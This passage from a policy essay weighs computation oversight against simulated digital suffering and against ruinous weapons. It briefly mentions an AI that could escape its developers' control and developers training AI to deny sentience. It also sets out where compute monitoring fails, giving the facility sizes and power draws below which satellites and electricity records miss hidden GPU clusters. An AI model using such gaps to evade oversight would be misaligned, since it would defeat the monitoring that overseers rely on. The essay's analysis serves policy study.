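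A computer running a simulated mind draws power and gives off heat, as it would if it were forecasting the weather. Measurements of either may suggest what kind of job it is doing, but not whether anyone is in pain. When the owner has finished, he deletes the mind and the machine cools down. This leaves no body, and nobody reports the victim missing because nobody outside knew the victim existed.

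A firm that sells access to tormented simulated minds has customers and staff who might report it. A lone sadist has neither, and an AI that creates people by accident may have no witnesses.

Simulated suffering is also harder to catch in time when the mind runs fast. If Bostrom and Shulman are right that subjective time runs in proportion to computing speed, a mind running at a hundred times normal speed lives through more than eight years between monthly inspections. A month's delay may matter less with weapons, because an inspector may still find the weapon and take it apart.

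### Which computers an outsider can find

Inspectors have to find a computer before they can look inside it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a facility can be before outsiders can no longer find it. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI work.) They are concerned with catastrophic AI rather than digital minds, but heat and power use are the same for both.

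They think an international agreement could track new chips and monitor the facilities its members declare, even if the rules covered small amounts of computing. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the building that houses it. In principle, this works for ten chips as well as for ten thousand. Inspectors would have the most trouble with chips that already existed when the agreement started and that their owners did not declare.

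A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can reliably detect it. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the building needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The facility takes up only about 2,000 square metres, and ordinary buildings that size rarely have such equipment. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

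A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits into a 12-metre container, with the kind of packaged air conditioning that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have. At that size the facility has no distinctive outward sign, so better cameras on aircraft would not help to identify it.

Electricity records stop being useful at about the same scale. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which inspectors could check one by one. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts, the power draw of 100 H100-equivalents, is 10,000 to 30,000. A steady load of that size would also not stand out among the millions of mid-sized businesses.

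The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study. Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images, and it found every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. Four cases are too few to establish where detection stops, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that more effort might find smaller facilities and that intelligence agencies may have abilities they do not publish. If owners try to hide their facilities, however, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undiscovered ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

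Sales records and company documents help only partly. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips whose owners are unknown to outsiders. Most of those owners presumably have nothing to hide. The analysis also leaves out gaming cards and ordinary processors, though for some purposes that may not matter.

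### How many minds fit below the limit

This may matter a great deal for simulated suffering, because nobody knows how much computing a mind needs. Estimates usually start from the human brain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the answer in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

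The method Carlsmith trusts most is to count what the brain's parts do. In simplified form, a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, each receives about one signal a second, and a computer needs perhaps 10 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Other reasonable numbers for the synapses, signals and operations can easily change the result by a factor of a hundred either way, and he finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He also scales up from artificial systems that do the work of one part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, but gives the results less weight. A third method gives an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and at the brain's temperature its 20 watts or so would be enough for at most roughly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match what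 the brain does, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

Newer work has not narrowed the range much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* adopts 10¹⁶ as a deliberately rough yardstick, with estimates in the literature ranging from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. Estimates tend to be higher for copying a brain than for matching its abilities. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* includes a 2008 figure of 10¹⁸ for an emulation that reproduces the electrical spikes of individual neurons.

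An H100 performs just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work, so on Carlsmith's central estimate one chip has enough raw processing power for one human-like mind running at normal speed. The number of minds that fit in a facility is then its number of chips multiplied by 10¹⁵ and divided by the computation per mind:

| FLOP/s per mind | Where the figure comes from | Minds on 100 H100-equivalents (0.1 MW) | Minds on 1,000 (1 MW) | Minds on 10,000 (10 MW) |
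|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | Reference value from 2026 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of both ranges | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10¹⁸ | Emulation of individual neurons' spikes | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10²¹ | Under 10 per cent chance that more is required | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

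On the central estimate, a person could run a hundred human-like minds in a container with no distinctive outward sign, and up to ten thousand in a building that satellites might miss. A fraction in the table means that a mind would run slower than normal. If a mind requires 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a hundred chips could run one at a tenth of normal speed, so it would experience about two and a half hours a day. If it requires 10²¹, running one at normal speed would take a million chips and about a gigawatt, so no one could do it unnoticed.

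The table counts only processing power, and memory may be the tighter constraint. According to *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a summary posted on LessWrong, memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips now limit simulations on the scale of mammal brains more than processing does. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the information in a human cortex at about 10¹⁵ bytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding one cortex would take 12,500 of them, which is above the satellite limit. Storing only one byte for each of the roughly 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex would still fill about 2,000 chips. Carlsmith mentions that the researcher Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the connections in his brain simulation and had to regenerate them at every time step, which saves memory but requires more computation.

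Whether an inspector could find a simulated mind by looking for large facilities depends on the kind of mind. With today's chips, a synapse-by-synapse copy of a person running at full speed would probably need a facility that draws at least a couple of megawatts, and perhaps one large enough for satellites to find. A mind with human abilities but a more compact design might fit on one chip. An inspector who relies on facility size would therefore have a fair chance of finding copies of people, whose experiences we know most about, but almost no chance of finding the compact minds, which are the strangest to us.

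None of these numbers estimates how much computation suffering requires. Carlsmith asks how much would match the brain's performance at tasks, which leaves open whether that much would produce consciousness. Processing power alone does not produce a mind. Researchers in Japan have simulated 68 billion neurons of a human-scale cerebellum, nearly four-fifths the number in a whole brain, on a supercomputer capable of about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. They used simplified neurons, and most work of this kind aims to show that a machine can handle a network of that size.

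Suffering might also require much less computation than a human brain performs. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, against a human's 86 billion. If the required computation shrinks in proportion to the neuron count, a hundred H100s have the processing power for about 120,000 mouse-like minds, though by the memory measure they could hold only about ten. Carlsmith cites an older chip, the V100, which cost about $10,000 and could do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. On these assumptions, one V100 has the processing power for more than a hundred mouse-like minds.

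The same limit may matter less for security. If building a dangerous AI takes 10,000 chips, an agency that finds every facility of that size can ignore the containers, though Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the number will fall as algorithms improve. An agency looking for simulated suffering may be unable to ignore them even now, because on the central estimate a single chip can run a human-like mind. The million or so chips without a known owner could together run a million such minds.

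### Why finding the computer is not enough

An inspector who finds an enrichment plant has evidence of enrichment, but one who gains access to a computer full of digital minds does not thereby have evidence of suffering. Such computers may soon be common. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) suggests that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, although his range covers several orders of magnitude. He expects the typical one to be a virtual friend, a personal secretary or a character in a computer game, and he doubts that a chip shortage will limit their number.

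Shiller counts systems by traits that anyone can check, such as stable goals, a consistent personality, general intelligence, and the ability to learn and to act in an open-ended environment. He does not claim that these systems will have experiences. He chose these traits because it is easier to tell which systems look like candidates for moral concern than which ones really are. An inspector could use his list to decide which programs to examine more closely, but not to judge whether they suffer, because a cheerful artificial secretary and a wretched one could score the same. Even counting the victims may be difficult, since one model on one group of chips might generate the conversation for a hundred virtual friends.

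An inspector may learn little by asking a program how it feels, because a developer can train it to say that it is happy, or to beg for its life, whatever it feels, if anything. Reading the code would not reveal this either, because nobody can yet tell what a system feels by examining its circuits, whether electronic or biological. Theories of consciousness do not settle the question, since they range from views on which electrons have some slight experience to views on which human consciousness is an illusion.

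### Access Monitor Prevent

Saad and Bradley, the philosophers whose work on brain emulations came up in the previous section, have proposed Access Monitor Prevent as a way around this ignorance. It would allow people to create only those advanced digital systems whose experiences can be inferred from the human case, monitor what states the systems enter, and keep them out of states associated with suffering.

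The result depends on the access step. A system passes this step if it is "functionally connected" to a normally functioning human, meaning a conscious, rational adult without cognitive impairments, psychiatric disorders, drugs or implants. Two systems are functionally connected if one could turn into the other through a series of changes that each replace no more than a tenth of the system and preserve the organisation that determines its behaviour. The laws of nature must permit these changes, but nobody has to carry them out.

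David Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument, named for the felt qualities of experience, gives a reason to think such a connection would be evidence about experience. In it, a woman looks at a red apple while surgeons replace her neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips that do the same job. Suppose that once she is entirely silicon, she experiences green where she used to experience red. Then there must be a point in the series where a small change flips the colour, and the surgeons could switch her back and forth across it. The apple would seem to turn from red to green and back, but she would keep saying that nothing had changed, because the chips do exactly what the neurons did. It is hard to believe that a rational, attentive person could miss this, so the natural conclusion is that her experience never changed much and that the silicon brain also sees red. Saad and Bradley apply the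 argument to pain as well as to colour.

If a test shows that a digital system's inner states resemble human ones closely enough, evidence about human suffering applies to it too. People in pain groan, complain and protect the injured part, and neuroscientists are learning which patterns of brain activity accompany their distress. An overseer can then monitor the system for counterparts of these signs.

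To prevent suffering, the operator can either shield the system from whatever would cause it, or change how the system processes it. The operator cannot simply remove the part that registers pain, because the system would then no longer correspond to any normal human, and the overseer would have no grounds for saying what it felt.

The argument only rules out large differences between the digital mind's experience and the human's, and only if the digital mind is conscious at all. That is enough for an overseer, who can know that a system feels nothing like agony without knowing exactly what it feels. Supporters of some theories can reject the argument. Integrated information theorists, for example, think the physical hardware matters, so they can say that the woman's experience really does change or fade. The argument also may not apply to all ordinary emulations. The surgeons give each neuron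 its own chip, whereas an emulation in a data centre is software spread across thousands of processors, and Saad and Bradley leave open which emulations would pass.

The practical limits are more serious. Someone has to establish that a system is functionally connected before building it, because building it to find out would break the rule. This would take a theory that can predict the result of a replacement nobody performs, which Saad and Bradley call a formidable technical problem. They think brain emulation suits the strategy best, since an emulation copies human organisation by design.

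Nearly all current AI would fail. It is made by machine learning, in which a network adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings to perform better on examples, and nothing in that process pushes the network towards being organised like a human brain. Saad and Bradley accept this consequence and regard creating advanced minds this way as morally risky. They do not say exactly where "advanced" begins, but they exclude anything sold in electronics shops when they wrote.

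They consider several ways to loosen the rule. An overseer might accept a coarser resemblance to humans, requiring a system to match a person only in certain tasks. But under a coarse enough standard, a laptop would count as connected to its owner, and the argument about the apple would no longer support any conclusion about experience. An overseer might also use approved systems as the starting point for further approvals. A mind could then gain 1 per cent more memory at each round and improve greatly over time, but the evidence about its feelings would get a little weaker at every step. They also discuss allowing some suffering where the sufferer benefits and has a worthwhile life overall, and admit that this could be the start of a slippery slope.

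Under the strategy, if a machine is running an approved emulation, the inspector checks its states against the human markers and reports what she finds. If it is running any other advanced system, she doesn't have to decide whether that system suffers, because its owner has already broken the rules by creating it. Checking for a licence is far easier than judging whether a system is in pain, but only because the rule forbids almost everything that AI companies now make. A ban that broad would push the cost of joining a regime far above the 0.5 per cent of income assumed in the previous section's model, and even a sympathetic government might refuse. Under a milder rule, the inspector would again have to decide whether a system suffers, which she cannot do.

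Saad and Bradley say that the strategy would prevent digital suffering altogether only if everybody adopted it, but they think it could still reduce the risk if some people did. A person who sets out to torment minds will not apply for a licence, so the useful part of the strategy against him is the list of human markers, which an inspector could use on any emulation she found.

### An inspector that forgets

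An inspector can use a test for suffering only on computers they are allowed to search, and people have good reasons to keep strangers out of theirs. A search for hidden minds would have to include private files, because a file's name may not match its contents.

Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that would have full access to the machine and then forget everything except its verdict, which no human inspector can do. They add that its source code could be public, so that the owner, the government and everyone else could confirm that it did what its makers claimed. The owner would also need to know that the published program is the one reading his files, and that nothing on the government's side is recording what it sees.

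Rival states would worry that the other side had hidden something in the inspector. For bots that enforce treaties, Bostrom and Shulman propose that the less technically able party should design the bot and the more able party should examine it, because the more able party can detect any flaw the other plants. The procedure would also work for inspectors if the less able party could build a good enough one.

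An inspector that forgets what it has seen protects the privacy of innocent owners, but it also makes guilty ones harder to convict. Suppose the inspector reports that a man is torturing forty minds, and the man says that they are characters in a game and feel nothing. If the dispute were about an illegal weapon, both sides could send samples to a laboratory. Here the evidence is a computation that the inspector no longer remembers and that the owner may have erased. The inspector could keep a sealed copy whenever it reported a crime, but then it would forget only what it saw of people it cleared, and the government would hold the files of any innocent owner accused by mistake.

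The court also cannot simply run the program again. Rerunning declared computations is a standard proposal for verifying AI agreements, and Koopmanschap and Barten list it among the methods available to inspectors. It works well for checking how a company trained a model. But on Bostrom and Shulman's view that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one, rerunning a simulation of forty tortured minds would torture them a second time. Investigators would have to work from stored records of the minds' states without running them, or rerun a brief passage and accept the harm. An inspector's program could also create another sufferer if it modelled a mind in enough detail to work out what it was feeling.

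An inspector, even one that forgets, cannot search a computer that nobody knows about. Bostrom and Shulman also caution that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide in a digital world, which would limit even an inspector with a warrant. The inspector's forgetting makes searches more tolerable to the owners of known machines. This could indirectly help to find hidden machines, if owners who no longer feared a search were willing to register them.

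### When there is no later chance

A government that misses a weapons project on a computer can still guard uranium, watch ports and listen for a test, but if it misses simulated suffering there, it has no other place to look. A defender of the suffering rationale can therefore argue that the government needs computer checks more for suffering than for weapons, however poor those checks may be. The defender can still accept all the points above, which seem to support the critic who says that rules against simulated suffering would work less well than rules against weapons.

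An invented example shows how much later checks can matter. Suppose a weapons project has to pass four checks after it leaves the computer, and each check stops 40 per cent of the projects that reach it. About 13 in 100 get through (0.6 to the fourth power). If computation oversight also catches 30 per cent of projects at the start, about 9 in 100 get through, so the oversight prevents four successes. People who torment digital minds face no later checks, so oversight of the same quality cuts their successes from 100 in 100 to 70 and prevents thirty. An inspector who caught only 4 per cent of these cases would prevent about as many successes as one who caught 30 per cent of the weapons projects.

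The example favors the defender by treating the four checks as independent. A group that can obtain restricted material unnoticed is probably good at avoiding the other checks too, so the later checks would stop fewer projects and early detection would matter more than the calculation suggests. The defender's advantage also shrinks for weapons with the fewest stages. If a cyber weapon faces only one later check, the same oversight prevents 18 successes in 100. The calculation also counts cases rather than victims. Four more nuclear weapons could do more or less harm than thirty more cruel people with servers, depending on how many minds the servers hold.

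Even if no other check existed, inspection would be useless if it caught nobody, and the chance of finding anything on a single chip in a private house may be close to zero. Authorities can also oversee computing before a simulated mind reaches the house. They could guard brain scans, make developers answer for the minds they release, and require companies that rent out computers to know what their customers are running. These checks would catch many people without anyone reading private files, but they would miss those who already had a copy of a mind and a machine to run it on. Defenders of content inspection want it for this reason.

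Bostrom and Shulman rely on an analogy with child protection. Officials wait for a sign of abuse before they enter a home, so innocent families are mostly safe from searches. But a digital mind in a sealed computer gives no sign, so officials who waited for one would hardly ever search. To protect such minds, they would have to search the machines of people they had no reason to suspect.

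## Irreversible catastrophe and harm that adds up

Inspectors will miss some cases however many computers they search. How much a miss matters depends on what people can do afterwards. If inspectors miss a project to make a pathogen that kills most of humanity, there may be nobody left to improve the inspections. A government that finds out late about a building full of tormented simulated minds can still close the building and change the law.

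### Learning from mistakes

People have learned to manage most dangers by trial and error. After epidemics, car accidents and the Chernobyl disaster, survivors could work out what had gone wrong. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argues that this method fails for disasters that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. With "no opportunity to learn from errors", people have to foresee such a disaster and pay to prevent it before it has happened even once. He thinks they may find it hard to take these disasters seriously enough, because nobody has witnessed one.

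Bostrom calls such outcomes terminal, and contrasts them with endurable ones, from which people can recover. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable. Simulated suffering also looks endurable, because a country that discovers its companies have been running a million miserable minds still has the courts and police to stop those companies.

But a society has to discover the suffering before it can end it, and a mind in a sealed computer is easier to miss than a deadly outbreak. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also point out that developers will have an economic reason to train AI systems to deny that they are sentient, whether or not they are. The suffering could therefore go on for decades even if the society were able to end it.

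Ending simulated suffering does not undo what minds have already gone through. Bostrom notes that a disaster humanity survives can still be terminal for a person or a persecuted group. If someone torments a mind and then deletes it, a reform ten years later cannot help that mind unless somebody kept a copy.

### Saved minds and compensation

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what counts as death for a digital being that people can restore from a stored copy with its memories intact. If a copy survives, a later government could wake the victim, apologise and give it a good life, which nobody can do for people killed by a pathogen.

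How far a saved copy makes compensation possible depends on when it was saved. Suppose a man saves an emulation on Monday, torments it all week, saves it again on Friday and then deletes the running version. The Friday copy remembers the week and can accept or refuse an apology, though it may need long treatment before it can enjoy anything. The Monday copy has no memory of the week. If personal identity can branch, as Michael Cerullo holds, the Monday copy and the mind that suffered are both continuations of the same earlier person. But the Monday copy is not a continuation of the sufferer, so compensating it would be rather like compensating the identical twin of a man who died under torture.

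A torturer has good reason to destroy the Friday copy. Investigators might be able to reconstruct it by running the Monday copy on exactly the same inputs, but that would torment a mind a second time. An AI that accidentally creates people while making a forecast has no reason to save copies of them at any stage.

Compensating victims does not undo their suffering. Some people think a long happy life can outweigh a terrible week for the person who lives through both, while others think nothing makes up for extreme agony. If the law treated compensation as settling the matter, a rich operator could also torture victims and pay for it. Restoring a saved copy can therefore do more to reverse a deletion than to make up for suffering.

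### How many attempts a regime has to stop

Suppose that people make an average of ten attempts a year to do something a regime forbids, and that each attempt is independent of the others. If *m* attempts succeed in an average year, the chance that at least one succeeds in any given year is

1 − e⁻ᵐ

where e is about 2.718. A regime that stops 90 per cent of attempts lets through an average of one a year, so there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one success each year. A regime that stops 99.9 per cent lets through one in a hundred years on average, and the yearly chance falls to 1 per cent. The last column of the table shows how much suffering the same regime would prevent if the attempts were cases of simulated suffering, all equally bad.

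| Attempts stopped | Average successes a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in 20 years | Suffering prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | Almost certain | Almost certain | 0% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.3% | Almost certain | 50% |
| 90% | 1 | 63% | Almost certain | 90% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% | 86% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.01 | 1% | 18% | 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 0.001 | 0.1% | 2% | 99.99% |

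Suppose there are ten independent attempts a year, and any one that isn't stopped would ruin civilisation. A regime that stops half of them is almost useless, because it lowers the yearly risk by less than a percentage point. Raising the share stopped from 90 to 99 per cent lowers the risk by more than 50 points. Even a regime that stops 99.9 per cent leaves an 18 per cent chance of ruin within twenty years and a 63 per cent chance within a century. This is why Bostrom (2019) wants preventive policing to work with "extremely high reliability". With simulated suffering, each extra percentage point of cases stopped prevents the same amount of harm, so a regime that stops half the cases prevents half as much harm as a perfect one.

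Preventing weapons can therefore justify deeper intrusion. The people behind the last few attempts to make them tend to be the best at hiding, and to stop them an overseer may have to read private files and watch people who have given no cause for suspicion. An overseer who wants to reduce simulated suffering can do a great deal of good without pursuing the hardest cases, for example by inspecting large companies and requiring firms that rent out computers to check their customers.

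Partial enforcement may also deter a larger share of the people who inflict simulated suffering than of those who want to destroy civilization. Bostrom worries about people who would go ahead even if they were certain to get caught. But a company that sells access to tormented minds wants to stay in business, so a 50% chance of losing its licence may be enough to make it stop. A regime that could catch half of such companies might therefore prevent much more than half of the suffering they would cause.

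Weapons justify intrusive oversight, but it does not have to be oversight of computers. In the earlier example, a weapons project has to pass four later checks that each stop 40 per cent of projects, so about 13 per cent get through. With ten projects a year, the chance of at least one success is 73 per cent a year, and computation oversight that catches 30 per cent of projects at the start only reduces that chance to 60 per cent. But if each of the four later checks stopped 82 per cent, together they would stop 99.9 per cent without anyone inspecting a computer. The case for reading programs is strongest for dangers with few later checks, such as cyber weapons or an AI that could escape its developers' control.

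### When partial coverage is enough for weapons

Most weapons are not ruinous. The atomic bombs dropped in 1945 destroyed two cities, and the loss of a city falls far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The harm from weapons that are not ruinous adds up case by case, as it does with simulated suffering, so stopping 90 per cent of attacks would prevent about 90 per cent of the deaths.

Some future weapons may be different. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a single release of an engineered pathogen could kill most people on Earth without very substantial defences, such as stockpiles of hazmat suits. In a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson was sceptical that individuals and small groups were becoming able to do more damage, as he had yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. Past data cannot rule out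 a new kind of weapon, but Hanson's objection is a good reason not to assume that one already exists.

Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. It might take one, or hundreds, or many thousands. In a rough calculation, Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of destructive people would then prevent devastation only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, and he estimates that this would reduce the risk by about 5 to 10 per cent. His estimate fits a range of three to six orders of magnitude, since a halving covers about 0.3 of one. By the same arithmetic, stopping 90 per cent of them covers one order of magnitude and would reduce the risk by about 17 to 33 per cent.

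Partial coverage is worth more when attempts are rare. If somebody tries to ruin civilisation once a century on average, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent without oversight, and a regime that stops 90 per cent of attempts cuts it to about 0.1 per cent. Near-total coverage is therefore essential only if such attempts are frequent. Bostrom says in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value on many theories of value.

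Better defences can keep a weapon from being ruinous. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that vaccines, drugs and protective equipment could reduce the risk from pathogens without a surveillance state. If an outbreak that would have killed most people kills one in a thousand instead, the survivors can learn from it, and the government has less reason to search everybody.

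### How much simulated suffering there could be

A defender of the suffering rationale can accept the calculation above and still argue that accumulated suffering may exceed the harm any weapon could do. Once a digital mind exists, another copy needs only storage and computing. If each of the world's 20 million or so frontier AI chips matched an H100, they could run about 20 million human-like minds on Carlsmith's central estimate. Running minds faster would not raise this total, because a mind running a hundred times as fast uses a hundred times as much computing, but it would let a single victim live through a century of torment in a year.

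For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about how many digital minds there might be and how they would fare. The participants included 18 people who studied digital minds; 18 in AI research and policy; 7 professional forecasters; 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics; and 4 who claimed no specific expertise. They gave numerical estimates and explained their reasoning. The survey covered only minds that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human, which would presumably exclude an emulated mouse.

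The median participant put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90 per cent, and the chance that anyone will ever create one at 73 per cent. The median chance that one would exist was 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040 and 50 per cent by 2050.

Caviola and Saad then asked participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to forecast how digital minds' collective welfare capacity (their combined capacity to be benefited or harmed) would grow.

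| Collective welfare capacity equal to that of | Median forecast, years after the first digital mind | Mean forecast, without those who said "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33.2 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 497.6 |

The means are much higher because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or longer. One reason participants suggested for fast growth was that whoever could train one digital mind would have enough computing power to run thousands or millions of copies.

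A contented mind can have as much welfare capacity as a miserable one, so having that capacity does not imply suffering. The median forecast for the minds' net welfare after ten years was 5 (slightly positive) on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), but 20 per cent of those who answered expected it to be negative. Some participants thought that developers might design happy minds, partly because these might work better. Others feared that people would treat the minds as tools and that training might be painful.

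These forecasts are weak evidence. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important, since most participants had some connection to communities that take the idea seriously. The growth forecasts also depend on an assumption that many participants thought unlikely.

One argument in the survey was that a trillion minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would require 10²⁷ FLOP/s, and that effective computing is growing more than tenfold a year. Today's 20 million chips provide about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, one fifty-thousandth of the amount needed. The growth rate combines the size of the largest training runs with better training methods, and neither shows how fast the world's total stock of chips will grow or how efficiently a mind could run.

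Even much smaller numbers would be terrible. If the digital population were equivalent to a billion humans and one mind in a hundred was in torment, there would be 10 million victims at once. At a trillion there would be 10 billion, more than the number of people now alive. A regime that prevented 90 per cent of that suffering would still leave a billion victims, far more than any atrocity against humans has had.

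At that scale, each extra percentage point of coverage would spare 100 million minds. Even though suffering adds up case by case, a regime should keep extending coverage beyond 90 per cent until the burden of the next point outweighs its benefit. If there are enough victims, that could justify inspections as deep as those any weapon would justify.

The number of cases a regime stops can also be a poor guide to how much suffering it prevents. Suppose nine operators each torment a thousand minds, and a tenth torments a million. A regime that catches the nine stops 90 per cent of the cases but less than 1 per cent of the suffering. Catching only the tenth would prevent far more, and he is probably the easiest to find because he needs the most chips, unless he is in a country outside the regime. Caviola and Saad's participants expected companies to produce most digital minds (median 65 per cent),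 and their median shares were 40 per cent for the United States and 30 per cent for China. If they are right, rules for large companies in those two countries might protect most of the minds, although owners could still move copies elsewhere.

### Whether suffering could be worse than extinction

Extinction kills everyone alive and prevents all the lives that would have followed. People who count the loss of those future lives as a harm usually think extinction far worse than any disaster that leaves survivors. Negative utilitarians, who hold that only reducing suffering matters morally, do not count that loss as a harm. For them, extinction is bad because of the suffering of those who die. If a pathogen gave eight billion people a week of agony each, a billion tormented digital minds would undergo as much suffering in eight weeks, and they might go on suffering for years.

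The strict version of this view is hard to accept because it implies that painlessly ending all life would be good even if almost everyone were happy. But someone can reject the strict version and still think some futures would be worse than extinction. For example, if one mind in a hundred were in torment and the other ninety-nine were content, anyone who thought a year of torment outweighed more than ninety-nine years of contentment would consider that future worse than extinction.

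Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight would probably reach the opposite conclusion. The numbers that make simulated suffering look so large also make extinction look worse, because it would prevent trillions of happy lives. If the median survey participant's slight optimism is right, losing that future would be worse than keeping it, even with all its victims. Much of the disagreement between the two rationales therefore depends on a forecast of how many minds would suffer and a moral judgement about how bad their suffering is compared with ordinary happiness. Neither question is likely to be settled soon.

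Hanson warns against basing policy on very unlikely scenarios with extreme outcomes, since equally extreme scenarios may support the opposite policy. He was writing about weapons, but a trillion tormented minds is as extreme a scenario as human extinction. Someone who uses either scenario to justify overseeing computation cannot consistently dismiss the other as far-fetched.

### Regimes that never end

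An oversight regime could itself be an irreversible mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how advanced AI could help a government stay in power for a very long time. It could identify dissenters from vast amounts of surveillance data, and the government could replace its soldiers and officials with copies of an AI whose loyalty never changes. A world government would have no rivals to overthrow it. The same surveillance could also help stop bioterrorists or people plotting a coup. Under Bostrom's 2002 definition, a global tyranny that permanently and drastically curtailed humanity's potential would be an existential catastrophe.

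Suppose that a regime able to stop 99.9 per cent of attempts to cause ruin has a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, and that such a tyranny would be as bad as ruin. With ten attempts a year, the regime replaces almost certain ruin with a yearly risk of ruin or tyranny of about 3 per cent, so it is worth having. With one attempt a century, it raises the yearly risk from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, so people would be safer without it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* is more pessimistic, arguing that a surveillance state would probably do more harm than good even if people knew that a civilisation-destroying technology was coming.

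A tyranny might also make more people want to destroy the world. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of such people. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, but if a regime doubled the number of attempts to destroy the world, the remaining risk of catastrophe under it would roughly double.

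A regime against ruinous weapons is especially hard to end. After thirty years without a disaster, nobody can tell whether the inspections prevented one or were never necessary, and relaxing them to find out might be fatal. Rules against simulated suffering are easier to test, because a government could relax them in one region, see whether abuse returned, and restore them if it did. The test would be cruel if abuse returned, but it would not end civilisation.

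Rules against simulated suffering could become permanent in other ways. Caviola and Saad asked participants whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, setting aside feasibility. The median answer was 5 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), and only 8 of the 65 who answered thought it bad. One objection was that a temporary ban might become permanent and prevent a great many happy lives. A permanent regime might also enforce a mistaken test for suffering and protect only the minds that resemble humans.

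It would be worse if the overseers themselves ran the suffering minds. A government that inspected every computer but allowed nobody to inspect its own could secretly use miserable digital workers. If it could also identify and silence anyone who objected, the suffering would no longer be endurable in Bostrom's sense, because nobody could stop it.

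## Britain's suppression of the slave trade as enforcement for others

The hypothetical state in the model of joining refused a regime that cost 0.5 per cent of its income because it would pay only 0.1 per cent to protect outsiders. Britain once paid a much larger share to suppress the Atlantic slave trade. Parliament banned British subjects from the trade in 1807, and for the next sixty years British governments persuaded, bribed and threatened other countries until they stopped too. The victims were Africans, most of them taken to other countries' plantations, and the trade posed no danger to Britain. Britain's campaign is the best evidence on whether a state will pay for intrusive enforcement on behalf of outsiders.

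### What Britain paid

The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years. Between 1975 and 1996, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of their national income in foreign aid that didn't require recipients to buy the donor's goods.

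| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average 1808–67 |
|---|---|
| Suppression itself (ships, diplomacy, courts) | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners when Britain freed its own slaves | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Slave trade, including goods sold to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
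| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
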